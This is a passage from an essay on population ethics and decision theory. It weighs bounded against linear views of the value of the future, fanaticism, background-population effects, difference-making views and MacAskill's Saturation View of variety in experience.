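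If value is what one maximises in expectation, recklessness amounts to having no upper bound on value, and timidity to having one. Suppose for now that the tickets offer star systems instead of years and that the supply of stars is unlimited. The three simple curves, extended beyond 10^22 systems, then give very different results.

| Curve | Trades worth making | Chance that the last ticket works |
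|---|---|---|
| Linear | all 50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |
| Logarithmic | about 1,000 | 37% |
| Bounded | 1 | 99.9% |

If value is logarithmic, the trades stop being worth making only because the prizes grow too slowly. If the devil squared the prize at each trade after the first, the prize's logarithm would double each time, and all 50,000 trades would again be worth making.

The fact that everybody gets bored eventually might lead someone to accept timidity about years of life, but it doesn't apply to saving lives. Beckstead and Thomas give an argument against timidity in which each step risks little. Suppose we have a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could change the rescue mechanism so that, if activated, it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 otherwise, which is surely better. The next change makes it save 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise. After a thousand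 such steps, the mechanism saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A timid theory must sometimes judge this no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, so it must reject at least one step, even though each step saves only one fewer person in an unlikely case.

Timidity also implies extreme risk aversion near the upper bound on value. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, ten billion years of happy life come very close to that bound. One gamble gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. On the timid view, the first gamble is better, because the extra happy years add almost no value and the extra hour of misery still counts.

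The bounded curve v = 1 − 2^(−n) leads to the same kind of judgement about whole futures. Suppose one plan yields forty flourishing star systems if a fair coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, with a hundred billion people in each system. A rival plan yields all 10^22 systems on heads, but on tails it yields one system with one person fewer. The rival gains less than 10^−12 on heads and loses about 3.5 × 10^−12 on tails, so it is worse. Anyone who uses this curve must therefore accept that one missing person in a hundred billion matters more than nearly every reachable star, which few people would accept. If value also has a floor, the reverse problem arises, and it becomes worth risking vastly more suffering for a trivial gain elsewhere.

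Recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on any reckless theory, some game much like the St Petersburg game is better than every prize it can pay. The game pays prize x_n with probability 1/2^n. The prizes are chosen so that a 1/2 chance of x1 is better than some starting good, a 1/4 chance of x2 is better than x1 for certain, and so on. A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, and no evidence short of proof that the chance is zero would change her mind. Even people who doubt a reckless theory can face these problems, since on some ways of handling moral uncertainty, a little credence in the theory is enough to determine what they should choose.

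Denying transitivity keeps both intuitions, but someone who denies it can prefer each new ticket to her last one and then pay to get the first ticket back. Denying it would also remove the scale needed to say how much of the best possible future another future captures, because a future has no definite place in a circular ranking. Unbounded value would also still face Christiano's argument, which doesn't assume transitivity.

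### A defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers accept recklessness, which is usually called fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) begins with a donor who can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life with it, or to a physics project. The project has a chance of perhaps one in 10^100 of making it possible to run minds on exotic matter in the far future, which would create infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the physics project, and Wilkinson thinks this is correct.

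He admits that his own intuition disagrees, but he does not trust intuitions about small probabilities. In experiments, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000, and other subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These results weaken the objection from intuition, but they do little to show that the opposite judgement is correct.

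Wilkinson's positive arguments include a chain of trades like the devil's, and a case based on ancient Egypt in which anti-fanatics must let distant, unaffected events decide what is better. In another, a woman would take one unit of value for certain over a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million units, whatever the value of the rest of history. But she is very unsure of that value, partly because she knows little about the ancient Indus Valley. If her uncertainty is broad enough, the long shot gives her a better chance of reaching any given total, so it seems she should take it. Yet she knows that if historians told her the true value, whatever it was, she would switch to the sure unit.

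This argument is stronger against rules that ignore small probabilities than against a ceiling on value. On a bounded view, the ranking of the two options depends on how much value there already is, so the woman could not know in advance that she would switch. The Egyptian case is meant to discredit this dependence on existing value.

Jeffrey Russell replied in 2023 that fanatics face the same problem. Lin breaks the principle that one should already prefer what one knows one would prefer after learning more, and recklessness alone is enough to construct tickets like hers. The general form of the principle therefore refutes fanaticism instead of supporting it. Russell also found that restricted versions can support fanaticism, and that every consistent position is very strange. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023) defends the premises of the Egyptian argument against Russell and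 against a similar objection by Zachary Goodsell, so the dispute remains open.

### Whether real choices look like this

If Wilkinson is right that the future has no defined expected value when value is a sum over lives, we face something like these games in every choice. His model is the *Pasadena game*, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning 2^n/n if the number of tosses n is odd and losing 2^n/n if it is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which sums to about 0.69 in that order. Rearranging the same terms can give half that sum, or any other number. Since nothing about the game favours one order, it has no expected value.

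A smooth distribution can behave the same way. The *Agnesi curve* gives the value v a probability density of 1/(π(1 + v²)). It looks like an ordinary bell curve, but its tails are so thick that the good half contributes plus infinity to the expected value and the bad half contributes minus infinity.

If there is any chance that someone will one day play a Pasadena game with real value at stake, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Wilkinson does not rely on this argument, because we may know that such a game is physically impossible. His main argument is about the value produced after a date so late that we have no specific evidence about what happens afterwards. He models that value as a sum over separate clusters of civilisation that can found further clusters, and argues that the resulting distribution has no expected value either.

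De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) reached a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that gives a nonzero probability to every hypothesis a computer could calculate. If the agent's utility is unbounded, then, on certain further assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This is a problem for the reply that enormous prizes must be correspondingly improbable, because a short computer program can specify a number far larger than the inverse of any reasonable probability for that program.

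Solving Wilkinson's problem requires bounding value both above and below. With only an upper bound, the thick tail of bad futures would give every option an expected value of minus infinity. But a limit on how bad things can get is much harder to accept than a limit on how good they can get.

### Changing the treatment of risk instead

Another approach is to keep value linear and give small probabilities less weight. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly a healthy fifty-six-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such a man pays no attention to it. The rule fails if taken literally, because it would ignore every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards, each of which has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67.

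Beckstead and Thomas describe, but do not endorse, a better version called *tail discounting*. It ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at either end, up to some small probability, except to break ties. But saving 10^80 lives with a probability just under the threshold is no better than saving one life with a probability just over it. *In Defense of Timidity* tries to soften this by letting the threshold vary with the case, for example between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, but long shots with probabilities above that range remain as attractive as before.

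Even a sharp threshold for ignoring small probabilities would leave common-sense utopia far below the best feasible future. Suppose we ignore chances below one in a trillion. The utopia is then better than any gamble on the best feasible future with a smaller chance of success. But on the linear view, a two-in-a-trillion chance of 10^22 star systems is still worth twenty billion utopias. The threshold raises the utopia's place on the scale from 10^−22 to about 10^−12.

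Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* adjusts probabilities more gradually. Someone cautious might square them, so that a 1/8 chance of a gain counts as 1/64. Because the weight never reaches zero, a large enough prize can still outweigh a sure good, however improbable the prize is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Buchak therefore also has to disregard the smallest probabilities. Squaring would make the utopia as good as a 10^−11 chance of the best future. To make it as good as a coin toss for the best future while keeping value linear, someone would have to raise probabilities to the 73rd power, since (1/2)^73 is about 10^−22. Anyone that cautious would refuse to trade a sure good for a 99% chance of twice as much, because 0.99^73 is less than a half.

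In a paper on *stochastic dominance*, Christian Tarsney proposes a less demanding standard of rationality, on which only dominated choices are irrational. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Taken alone, a 50% chance of three units does not dominate one unit for sure. But suppose the value of everything else in the world follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1,000 units. The gamble then gives a higher chance of reaching every total, so it does dominate.

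By contrast, one may refuse a long shot in favor of one sure unit, however large the prize. Against the same background, the sure unit raises the chance of a total above zero by about 1 in 3,000, and a gamble with a smaller chance of winning cannot match that. This explains, without any ceiling on value, why ordinary risks are worth taking and absurd ones are optional. But the approach leaves many pairs of options unranked. A game that almost certainly yields more than another does not dominate it if it yields one unit less in a single very unlikely case.

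It also does not require preferring common-sense utopia to a gamble on the best feasible future. If value is linear and background uncertainty about value follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of only ten times the utopia's value, a 50–50 gamble between extinction and the best feasible future stochastically dominates the utopia. If the tails are much thinner, there may be no dominance, in which case either choice is permissible.

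### How low a ceiling the paradoxes support

The contradictions derived by Christiano and by Russell and Isaacs depend on prizes whose value grows without limit. Any upper bound on value removes these contradictions, even one so high that value is practically linear in the number of star systems, up to the 10^22 we might reach.

If 10^22 star systems is the limit, the linear view is not very paradoxical in practice. A St Petersburg game with prizes of 2^n systems reaches that limit after 73 tosses, so it is worth only about 74 systems. The devil can offer only 22 trades before reaching the limit, and the ticket then still works 98% of the time. The paradoxes could still arise from the small chance that physics allows far more systems, but a ceiling on value well above 10^22 systems would deal with that.

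Intuitions against long shots don't require a low ceiling on value either, since refusing a one-in-a-million chance of utopia implies only that utopia is worth less than a million times the sure alternative. And in realistic cases, a low ceiling doesn't satisfy these intuitions. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that we rarely choose between a certainty and a tiny chance. A vote slightly shifts the chance a candidate already has of winning, and a donation might slightly raise humanity's already fair chance of surviving. Tarsney proves that no theory can always refuse to trade a sure improvement for such minute shifts if it meets three conditions: preferences never form a cycle, a minimal dominance principle holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should allow some gambles to be neither better nor worse than a sure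 good, which would make the ranking of options incomplete.

Suppose that value follows the bounded curve on which one star system is worth half the maximum, and that humanity has an even chance of extinction or a near-best future. If one happy life is worth at most a hundred-billionth of a star system, then moving a hundred-billionth of the probability from extinction to the near-best future is about three times as good as adding that life now. For adding one life for certain to outweigh even a one-in-a-billion shift, the best possible future would have to be worth less than about half a billion lives, though more than eight billion people are alive today. With a ceiling low enough to remove this kind of fanaticism, the long-run future could add almost no value.

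## Why a bound on the value of the whole universe may change little

A low ceiling on value raises common-sense utopia's share of the best feasible value only if value from elsewhere has not already come close to the ceiling. When the ceiling applies to the whole universe, good lives in the past and in galaxies beyond our reach also count towards it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a ceiling would change almost nothing in practice. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only by a tiny proportion, and any smooth value function is nearly linear over a small enough range. Someone who accepts the ceiling would therefore rank our options much as someone with a linear view would, and common-sense utopia would again be worth about 10^−22 of the best feasible future.

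This argument works for some curves and fails for others. It also requires more certainty about the rest of the universe than anyone has.

### The large-worlds theorem

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general result of this kind. They use *background population* to mean the lives that exist whatever we choose, including those of past people and animals and of any inhabitants of places we can never affect. They assume a finite number of individuals and consider views on which the value of a world depends only on how many individuals have each level of lifetime wellbeing. As the background population grows, with its average wellbeing or its whole distribution of wellbeing held fixed, the ranking of any two options on many views that do not simply add up lives eventually agrees with the ranking on some view that does. The ratios between differences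 in value also come to agree, which matters for gambles.

Average utilitarianism is the simplest case. Suppose ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a hundred billion people at 1.5. If no one else exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.45, so the first option is better, and it would remain better however many people we added at 1.5. With a background of ten trillion lives at zero, the averages are about 0.002 and 0.016, so adding people is better. A background of about 4.3 billion such lives is enough to reverse the ranking. As the background grows, average utilitarianism's rankings approach those of a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average wellbeing.

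The same is true of *variable value* views, which multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. On these views, more people with equally good lives add less and less value, up to a limit, so the views have a ceiling of the relevant kind. Several egalitarian views also converge, but on prioritarianism.

One view in the paper, *geometric rank-discounting*, does not become linear. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. With a large background population, it gives almost absolute priority to whoever is worse off. If enough people already exist at level 100, then on this view adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000.

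These theorems do not cover bounded total utilitarianism, but a lemma in the proof provides a test for it. The test divides the change in value that an option makes, given the background, by a factor that depends only on the background. If the result approaches a simple sum over the added lives as the background grows, the view becomes linear.

### One curve that straightens and one that does not

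Let W be the universe's total wellbeing, measured in common-sense utopias, and let f(W) = W/(W + k). This curve has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it when W = k. If the background total is W0 and we add x, the value rises by

f(W0 + x) − f(W0) = (W0 + x)/(W0 + x + k) − W0/(W0 + k) = kx / [(W0 + k)(W0 + k + x)].

With K = W0 + k, this equals (k/K) × x/(x + K). The factor k/K is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The rest is the original curve with its halfway point moved from k to K. When K is much larger than x, x/(x + K) is close to the straight line x/K.

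The table sets k to 1 and assumes that the best feasible future adds 10^22 utopias, one for each star system.

| Background total | Value of common-sense utopia | Star systems needed for half the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10^6 | 10^−6 | 10^6 |
| 10^22 | 2 × 10^−22 | 3.3 × 10^21 |
| 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^−22 | 4.98 × 10^21 |

If the background universe already contains a million utopias, adding one more is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. But a civilisation that filled a single large galaxy would still be near-best, because its 10^11 star systems far outnumber the 10^6 utopias in the background. The view becomes linear over the whole range of feasible futures only if the background is much larger than anything we could add.

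Now take f(W) = 1 − e^(−W/k), which also has a ceiling of 1. Here

f(W0 + x) − f(W0) = e^(−W0/k) × (1 − e^(−x/k)).

On an exponential curve, a known background multiplies every difference in value by the same factor, so it changes no choice, including choices between gambles. The bounded curve 1 − 2^(−n) is exponential, with k equal to about 1.44 star systems. On that curve, common-sense utopia is worth half as much as the best feasible future whether the rest of the universe is empty or contains a billion flourishing galaxies. An exponential curve is nearly straight only over stretches much shorter than k. For the curve to be nearly linear up to 10^22 systems, k must be far above 10^22, and the ceiling is then far too high for common-sense utopia to be mostly-great.

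Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion, and among smooth rising curves only exponentials and straight lines have it. The exponential curve has it because a stretch counts as short only relative to the distance over which the curve's slope changes noticeably, and that distance is always about k. On W/(W + k), the distance grows with the background. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same argument from small changes against bounded views, but its example of a bounded function is the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches its ceiling exponentially, so a large positive background doesn't make it linear. If the gap to the ceiling shrinks even faster, for instance as e^(−W²), a larger background brings common-sense utopia's value closer to 1.

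Intuitions about common-sense utopia are little help in choosing between these curves. They might support a low upper bound, but they provide hardly any evidence about how the curve approaches it.

### How large the background is, and how certain we need to be

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that a hundred billion were alive at any time and a tenth died each year. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10^20 lives. Weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, with mice as the typical mammal, the mammals count for about as much as 10^13 humans.

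Even this smaller figure matters to an average utilitarian. Suppose that ten billion people have an average wellbeing of 1, that 10^17 future people would have an average of 2, and that the risk of losing that future is 50%. With no background lives, reducing the risk by one in a hundred million is worth a sacrifice of 0.00000002 units of wellbeing per person today. With 10^13 background lives at zero, it is worth 0.00004 units. With 10^20, it is worth 0.2 units, almost exactly what the matching critical-level view implies.

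Earth's past does much less to straighten the curve of a bounded total utilitarian, because the curve depends on total wellbeing rather than on the number of lives. Tarsney and Thomas think the average wellbeing of wild animals is probably close to zero and may be negative. If common-sense utopia lasted a billion years and each person lived for a century, it would contain 10^18 wonderfully happy people. The total wellbeing of everything that has lived on Earth so far may well be less than that of one such utopia.

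The argument for near-linearity therefore depends on life elsewhere. The universe as a whole appears to be at least 154 times as large as the part we can affect, so if civilisations arise independently in many places, about 99% of them are beyond our reach. If there were one for each region the size of ours, and each did as well as we possibly could, the background would be more than 10^24 utopias. Tarsney and Thomas stress that this is speculative. Alien lives might also be very bad on average, or good and bad lives might roughly cancel out, in which case the background total could be small however many civilisations there are.

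Even slight uncertainty about whether there is a large background can undermine the argument. Tarsney and Thomas extend their result to gambles only where a large enough background is certain to exist. Suppose that f(W) = W/(W + 1) and that the background is either zero or 10^24 utopias, whatever we do. With the large background, the best feasible future adds only about 10^−26 to the value of the universe. With no background, it adds almost 1. The possibility of no background therefore accounts for most of the expected value that the best feasible future adds, unless the probability of that possibility is extremely small. If that probability is 10^−24, common-sense utopia adds about 0.495 times as much expected value as the best feasible future.

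So even if other civilisations very probably exist, someone who maximises expected value on this curve should act almost as if humanity were alone, unless she is nearly certain that it is not. This keeps the view easygoing, but it lets an extremely improbable possibility determine her choices. That is uncomfortable, because many people want a ceiling on value in order to prevent this.

With the exponential curve, uncertainty about the background makes no difference as long as it is independent of what our options would achieve and the expected values are finite. But it matters if one plan works only if we are alone and another only if we are not. With a k of 1.44 systems, a background of a hundred utopias reduces the stakes by a factor of about 10^30, so the first plan will almost always be better.

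### Ancient Egypt and distant aliens

An older objection to bounded views is that they make today's choices depend on remote facts that seem irrelevant, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that the value of ancient societies or alien civilisations should affect what it is best to do now.

On bounded total utilitarianism, only choices involving risk depend on the background. Suppose again that f(W) = W/(W + 1), and that we must choose between one unit of wellbeing for certain and an even chance of three units or none. With no background, the sure unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.375. If the background total is above 2, the gamble is better. The background includes past wellbeing, so evidence that the ancient world was happier than we thought could change what we ought to do.

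A defender can reply that the dependence weakens as the background grows. If the background is known to be in the thousands, no plausible discovery about Egypt would reverse this choice. But a background that large would also make common-sense utopia worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible future.

The exponential curve is a better reply. A known background never changes any choice on this curve, so it avoids both the Egyptian objection and the argument for near-linearity. A serious drawback is that 1 − e^(−W/k) falls exponentially as the total drops below zero, so each further unit of suffering counts for more than the one before. Adding a floor would avoid this but bring back the dependence on the background. Without a floor, the curve also leaves Wilkinson's problem of thick tails unsolved.

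Some dependence on the background may also be reasonable, because if variety matters, so does whether similar lives already exist. The Saturation View depends on the background only to a limited extent.

Another reply is to count only what lies in our causal future, which excludes ancient Egypt and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people who share the same values against each other. In their example, two average utilitarians, here called Ann and Bob, each count only their own causal future. Ann chooses first, and must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after he chooses. Bob then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will ignore that life and create the one person at 6, so the average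 in Ann's future will be 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will create the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and her average will be 3.5. She therefore chooses the bad life, although both of them would prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### If the universe is infinite

Some cosmological models imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. If the total wellbeing outside our reach is infinite and positive, a bounded function of the total is already at its upper bound. Nothing we do can then raise or lower it, so extinction is as good as the best feasible future. Someone unsure whether the universe is infinite can therefore ignore the infinite case when comparing her options, because her choices make a difference only if the total is finite.

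Tarsney and Thomas suggest a more useful approach, treating an infinite background as the limit of larger and larger finite ones. We would then rank two options that differ only in a finite region as we would against any sufficiently large finite background. This makes value exactly linear in what we add if the curve is W/(W + k), but leaves the exponential curve's shape unchanged. An infinite universe therefore strengthens the argument for near-linearity only for curves that a finite background would already straighten.

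Neither approach is straightforward if the universe contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, because the total may then have no definite value and the average can depend on the order in which we count the lives.

### Valuing only the difference humanity makes

A ceiling can instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose the value of that difference is f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is what we add and common-sense utopia has x = 1. Common-sense utopia is then worth half of the maximum, however many other civilisations there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a view avoids their argument if its ceiling is low enough. However, the view needs a baseline for what would have happened without us. If aliens would have settled our galaxies, it is unclear whether we should subtract the good they would have done there.

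The main objection is that such views sometimes favour an option that is stochastically dominated in terms of the total value of the universe. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that this happens when people are averse to risk in the difference they make, and a ceiling is one form of risk aversion. Suppose a distant civilisation will fill three star systems if a fair coin lands tails and none if it lands heads. We can either fill two systems for certain, or fill six if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails.

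| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Value of our difference, on 1 − 2^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems for certain | 2 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Six on heads, none on tails | 6 | 3 | 0.49 |

The first plan leads to a universe with either two or five flourishing systems, with equal probability, and the second leads to one with either three or six, also with equal probability. The second is better for the universe, but the difference-making view favours the first. Any view that ranks gambles by the expected value of a rising function of the total, whether linear or bounded, favours the second.

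Greaves and colleagues also show that people with such preferences can together defeat the goals they share. A thousand civilisations might each choose between one flourishing system for certain and an independent even chance of three or none. On the same curve, each prefers the sure system, so together they fill a thousand systems. If they had all gambled, they would have filled about 1,500, with almost no chance of filling fewer than a thousand.

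Defenders can reply that Greaves and colleagues argue only that such preferences cannot express pure benevolence. They leave open whether other reasons, such as wanting one's life to be meaningful, could justify the preferences. Such reasons might excuse a cautious donor, but they do little to show that one future is better than another. Defenders can also question the dominance principle. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell gives counterexamples to its usual formulation when values are infinite or cannot be measured on a single scale. However, he thinks the idea behind the principle is sound, and the totals in the coin example are small whole numbers, so his counterexamples do not apply there.

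A more promising reply is to replace the difference-making view with an exponential ceiling on the universe's total value. The two views agree whenever the background is known, and the exponential view ranks the plans in the coin example correctly, with values of 0.93 and 0.86. It still has the drawbacks already described, the most serious being its treatment of large negative totals.

*Better difference-making views* suggests repairing difference-making instead, by sorting the possible outcomes before comparing them. In the coin example, the possible totals without us are 0 and 3. Filling two systems for certain raises them to 2 and 5, and the gamble raises them to 3 and 6. In this order, the gamble makes the larger difference both times, so the violation of dominance disappears. One drawback is that, on most of the repaired views, which of two options is better can depend on whether a third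 is available.

Sorting also makes the background matter again. If our uncertainty about distant civilisations is spread smoothly over a range much wider than 10^22 star systems, a chance p of filling all 10^22 systems raises almost every point in the sorted list by about p × 10^22 systems. Common-sense utopia raises every point by one. The two are equally good when p is 10^−22, which is the value of common-sense utopia on the linear view.

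## Thought experiments about utopia, repetition and variety

The paradoxes of tiny probabilities support a ceiling on value, but not a low one. The case for a low ceiling rests mainly on moral judgements about particular futures. The first is common-sense utopia, where everyone is free, safe and wonderfully happy, and none of them would gain anything if people also filled a billion other galaxies. *Easygoing liberalism* is Moorhouse and MacAskill's name for the view that abundance and personal freedom are enough for a mostly-great future, because what matters is that people can live the lives they want.

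They distrust this judgement, partly because people often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then get it and want something else. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might likewise come to see vast room for improvement. But this pattern could equally be a reason to distrust the later judgement, since someone who has grown used to paradise is not obviously a better judge of it than someone who has just arrived. It is harder to dismiss their other point, that a future can lose most of its potential without making anyone in it discontented. People who never exist cannot complain, so nobody will notice if their absence is a loss.

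### The repugnant conclusion and variable-value views

Total utilitarianism treats the absence of additional lives worth living as a loss. The best-known objection to it is that it implies the *repugnant conclusion*, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than any given population of excellent ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 formulation, which the Oxford blog Practical Ethics quotes, starts with at least ten billion excellent lives. For example, two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 have twice the total wellbeing of ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100.

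Giving up total utilitarianism does not by itself avoid the conclusion, because of Parfit's *mere addition paradox*. If the ten billion people rise from 100 to 101 and ten trillion people are added at 0.5, the original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so the change seems no worse. Giving everyone a wellbeing of 1 would then raise the average from 0.6 to 1 and remove the inequality, which seems better. If both judgements are right and "better than" is transitive, about ten trillion people with barely good lives are better than ten billion with excellent ones.

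A ceiling on value is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Bounded total utilitarianism still implies it, because it ranks futures by their total wellbeing when outcomes are certain. Critical-level views can avoid it without a ceiling. A ceiling avoids the conclusion only if it limits the value that extra people can add without limiting in the same way the value that better lives can add.

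Variable-value views do this. Thomas Hurka introduced them in 1983, and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed one in 1989 under the name Theory X′. In the simplest version, as Tarsney and Thomas write it, the value of a population is

V = ū × g(N),

where ū is average lifetime wellbeing, N is the number of people who ever live, and g rises with N by less and less towards a limit. Small populations are on the steep part of g, where the view resembles total utilitarianism. For large ones g is almost flat, and only the average matters.

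Suppose that g(N) = N/(N + 10^10). Ten billion people with wellbeing of 100 then have a value of 100 × 1/2 = 50, while any number of people with wellbeing of 1 have a value below 1. If common-sense utopia lasts long enough for 10^18 people to live in it, g is within a hundred-millionth of its limit, so the utopia is near-best provided that nobody could achieve a much higher average. But if the best feasible future had ten times the average wellbeing, the utopia would be worth only about a tenth as much, and adding more people at the same level would barely increase its value. Variable-value views can therefore imply that a near-best future needs close to the highest feasible average wellbeing, but not close to the largest feasible population.

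Their main cost appears in large populations, where they inherit the problems of averaging. The table starts with a trillion people at 100.

| Change | Average wellbeing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.0 |
| Add a trillion people at 50 | 75 | 74.6 |
| Add ten billion people at −10 | 98.9 | 97.9 |

On this view, adding ten billion miserable people is better than adding a trillion people with good lives. Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the *sadistic conclusion*, and it is at least as hard to accept as the repugnant conclusion.

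Theodore Sider described a different theory in 1991, without endorsing it. It sorts good lives from best to worst, counts the best in full, and gives each later life a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. If the fraction is 0.9, lives with welfare 1 can never be worth more than 10 in total, however many there are. But two people with welfare 5 are worth 9.5 together, while one with welfare 10 and one with welfare 0 are worth 10, so the same total welfare is worth more when it is distributed unequally.

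On both theories, an extra life can count for less because many others exist, whatever those others are like. (A large enough background population also makes variable-value views behave like critical-level ones, which removes their ceiling in practice.) A more selective theory would discount a life only if others closely resemble it.

### Whether a copy adds as much as the original

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer *Duplication* and the second *Unification*. If Unification is true, a civilisation that runs a billion identical blissful minds contains only one blissful experience. Its total wellbeing would level off as it added more identical minds, even if every unit of wellbeing counted equally.

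Bostrom argues for Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states produce two experiences, and against Unification, the view that they produce only one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, so pain would be no reason against doing it. In an infinite universe, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere, so Unification would also mean that nothing we did could create or prevent any experience. Your own brain might stop producing experience tonight because it had entered states that another brain in a distant galaxy had already been in.

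Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin instead of 2.7. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because observers with that reading are far more common. If each distinct experience exists only once, as Unification holds, they are not far more common, and we lose this reason to trust our reading.

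The number of experiences may be fractional. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise with an insulating sheet. Once the insulation is complete, the halves could respond separately to different inputs, and there are two minds. He argues that if the insulation is unreliable, the quantity of experience can in some cases lie between one and two.

Duplication is a view about how much experience there is, and it leaves open how much that experience is worth. A commenter on the post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether, setting Unification aside, two identical streams of experience might still be worth less than twice as much as one. Many people's sense that they are worth less comes from a case in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. MacAskill quotes it in *The Saturation View*, a set of replies to readers. Yudkowsky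 imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It replays "a single highly optimized experience" until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

This seems a terrible waste, perhaps because we imagine being bored by it. MacAskill asks whether you would choose for yourself a very long life full of different wonderful experiences, or one that repeats your single best moment again and again without ever boring you. He thinks many people would choose the varied life. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Saturation View* would choose the better experience every time, if he didn't remember having had it before. He points out that the twentieth viewing of a film is less enjoyable only because you remember the others.

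### How the Saturation View works

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Tarsney, develops the intuition against repetition into a theory. It compares two worlds. In *Variety*, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. In *Homogeneity*, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety.

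Most theories of population ethics favour Homogeneity over Variety because of the Pareto principle and anonymity. If everyone in Variety were raised to the level of its best-off person, the resulting world would be better than Variety by the Pareto principle. It would also have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so by anonymity the two would be equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill rejects this result and accepts Pareto and anonymity only in comparisons that hold the kinds of lives or experiences fixed.

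MacAskill grants that variety is often useful, and that people unsure what is good should hedge, but he thinks this does not fully explain the intuition in favor of variety. Suppose the whole world consists of one moment, repeated, and another moment, more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt, never happens because it is very slightly worse. This seems to him a tremendous loss. He adds that Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica of it, and that reaching the South Pole for the first time was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth.

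The theory begins with a space of all possible kinds of experience, in which similar kinds are close together. (It can also use whole lives, but MacAskill leans towards experiences.) Each experience adds *intensity* at its own point, in proportion to its wellbeing, and a smaller amount at points nearby. A concave function φ, which starts at 0 and approaches 1, converts the intensity at each point into *illumination*. The value of a world is the illumination from good experiences, added up over the whole space, minus the illumination from bad ones:

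V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point s, C(s) is the most value that point can contribute, and μ measures the size of regions. Total value cannot exceed the integral of C over the whole space, which is finite.

A toy version has nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. Each of the eight outer kinds spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. The central kind is always barely good or barely bad, and affects only its own cell. Every cell can contribute at most 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

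Suppose a world contains two "red" experiences, in a corner cell, with wellbeing 3 and 5. It also contains a "purple" one on the adjoining edge, with wellbeing 6, and a "turquoise" one in another corner, with wellbeing −4. The red total of 8 puts 2 in each of four cells. Purple puts 1 in each of six cells, including all four of the red ones. So four cells have a positive intensity of 3 and two have 1, while turquoise gives four cells a negative intensity of 1. The value of the world is

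(4 × 0.75) + (2 × 0.5) − (4 × 0.5) = 2.

Adding more red experiences could never raise the good part above 5, because the two cells that only purple reaches would stay at 0.5 each. An edge kind reaches six cells, so a world with only one kind of experience can be worth at most 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

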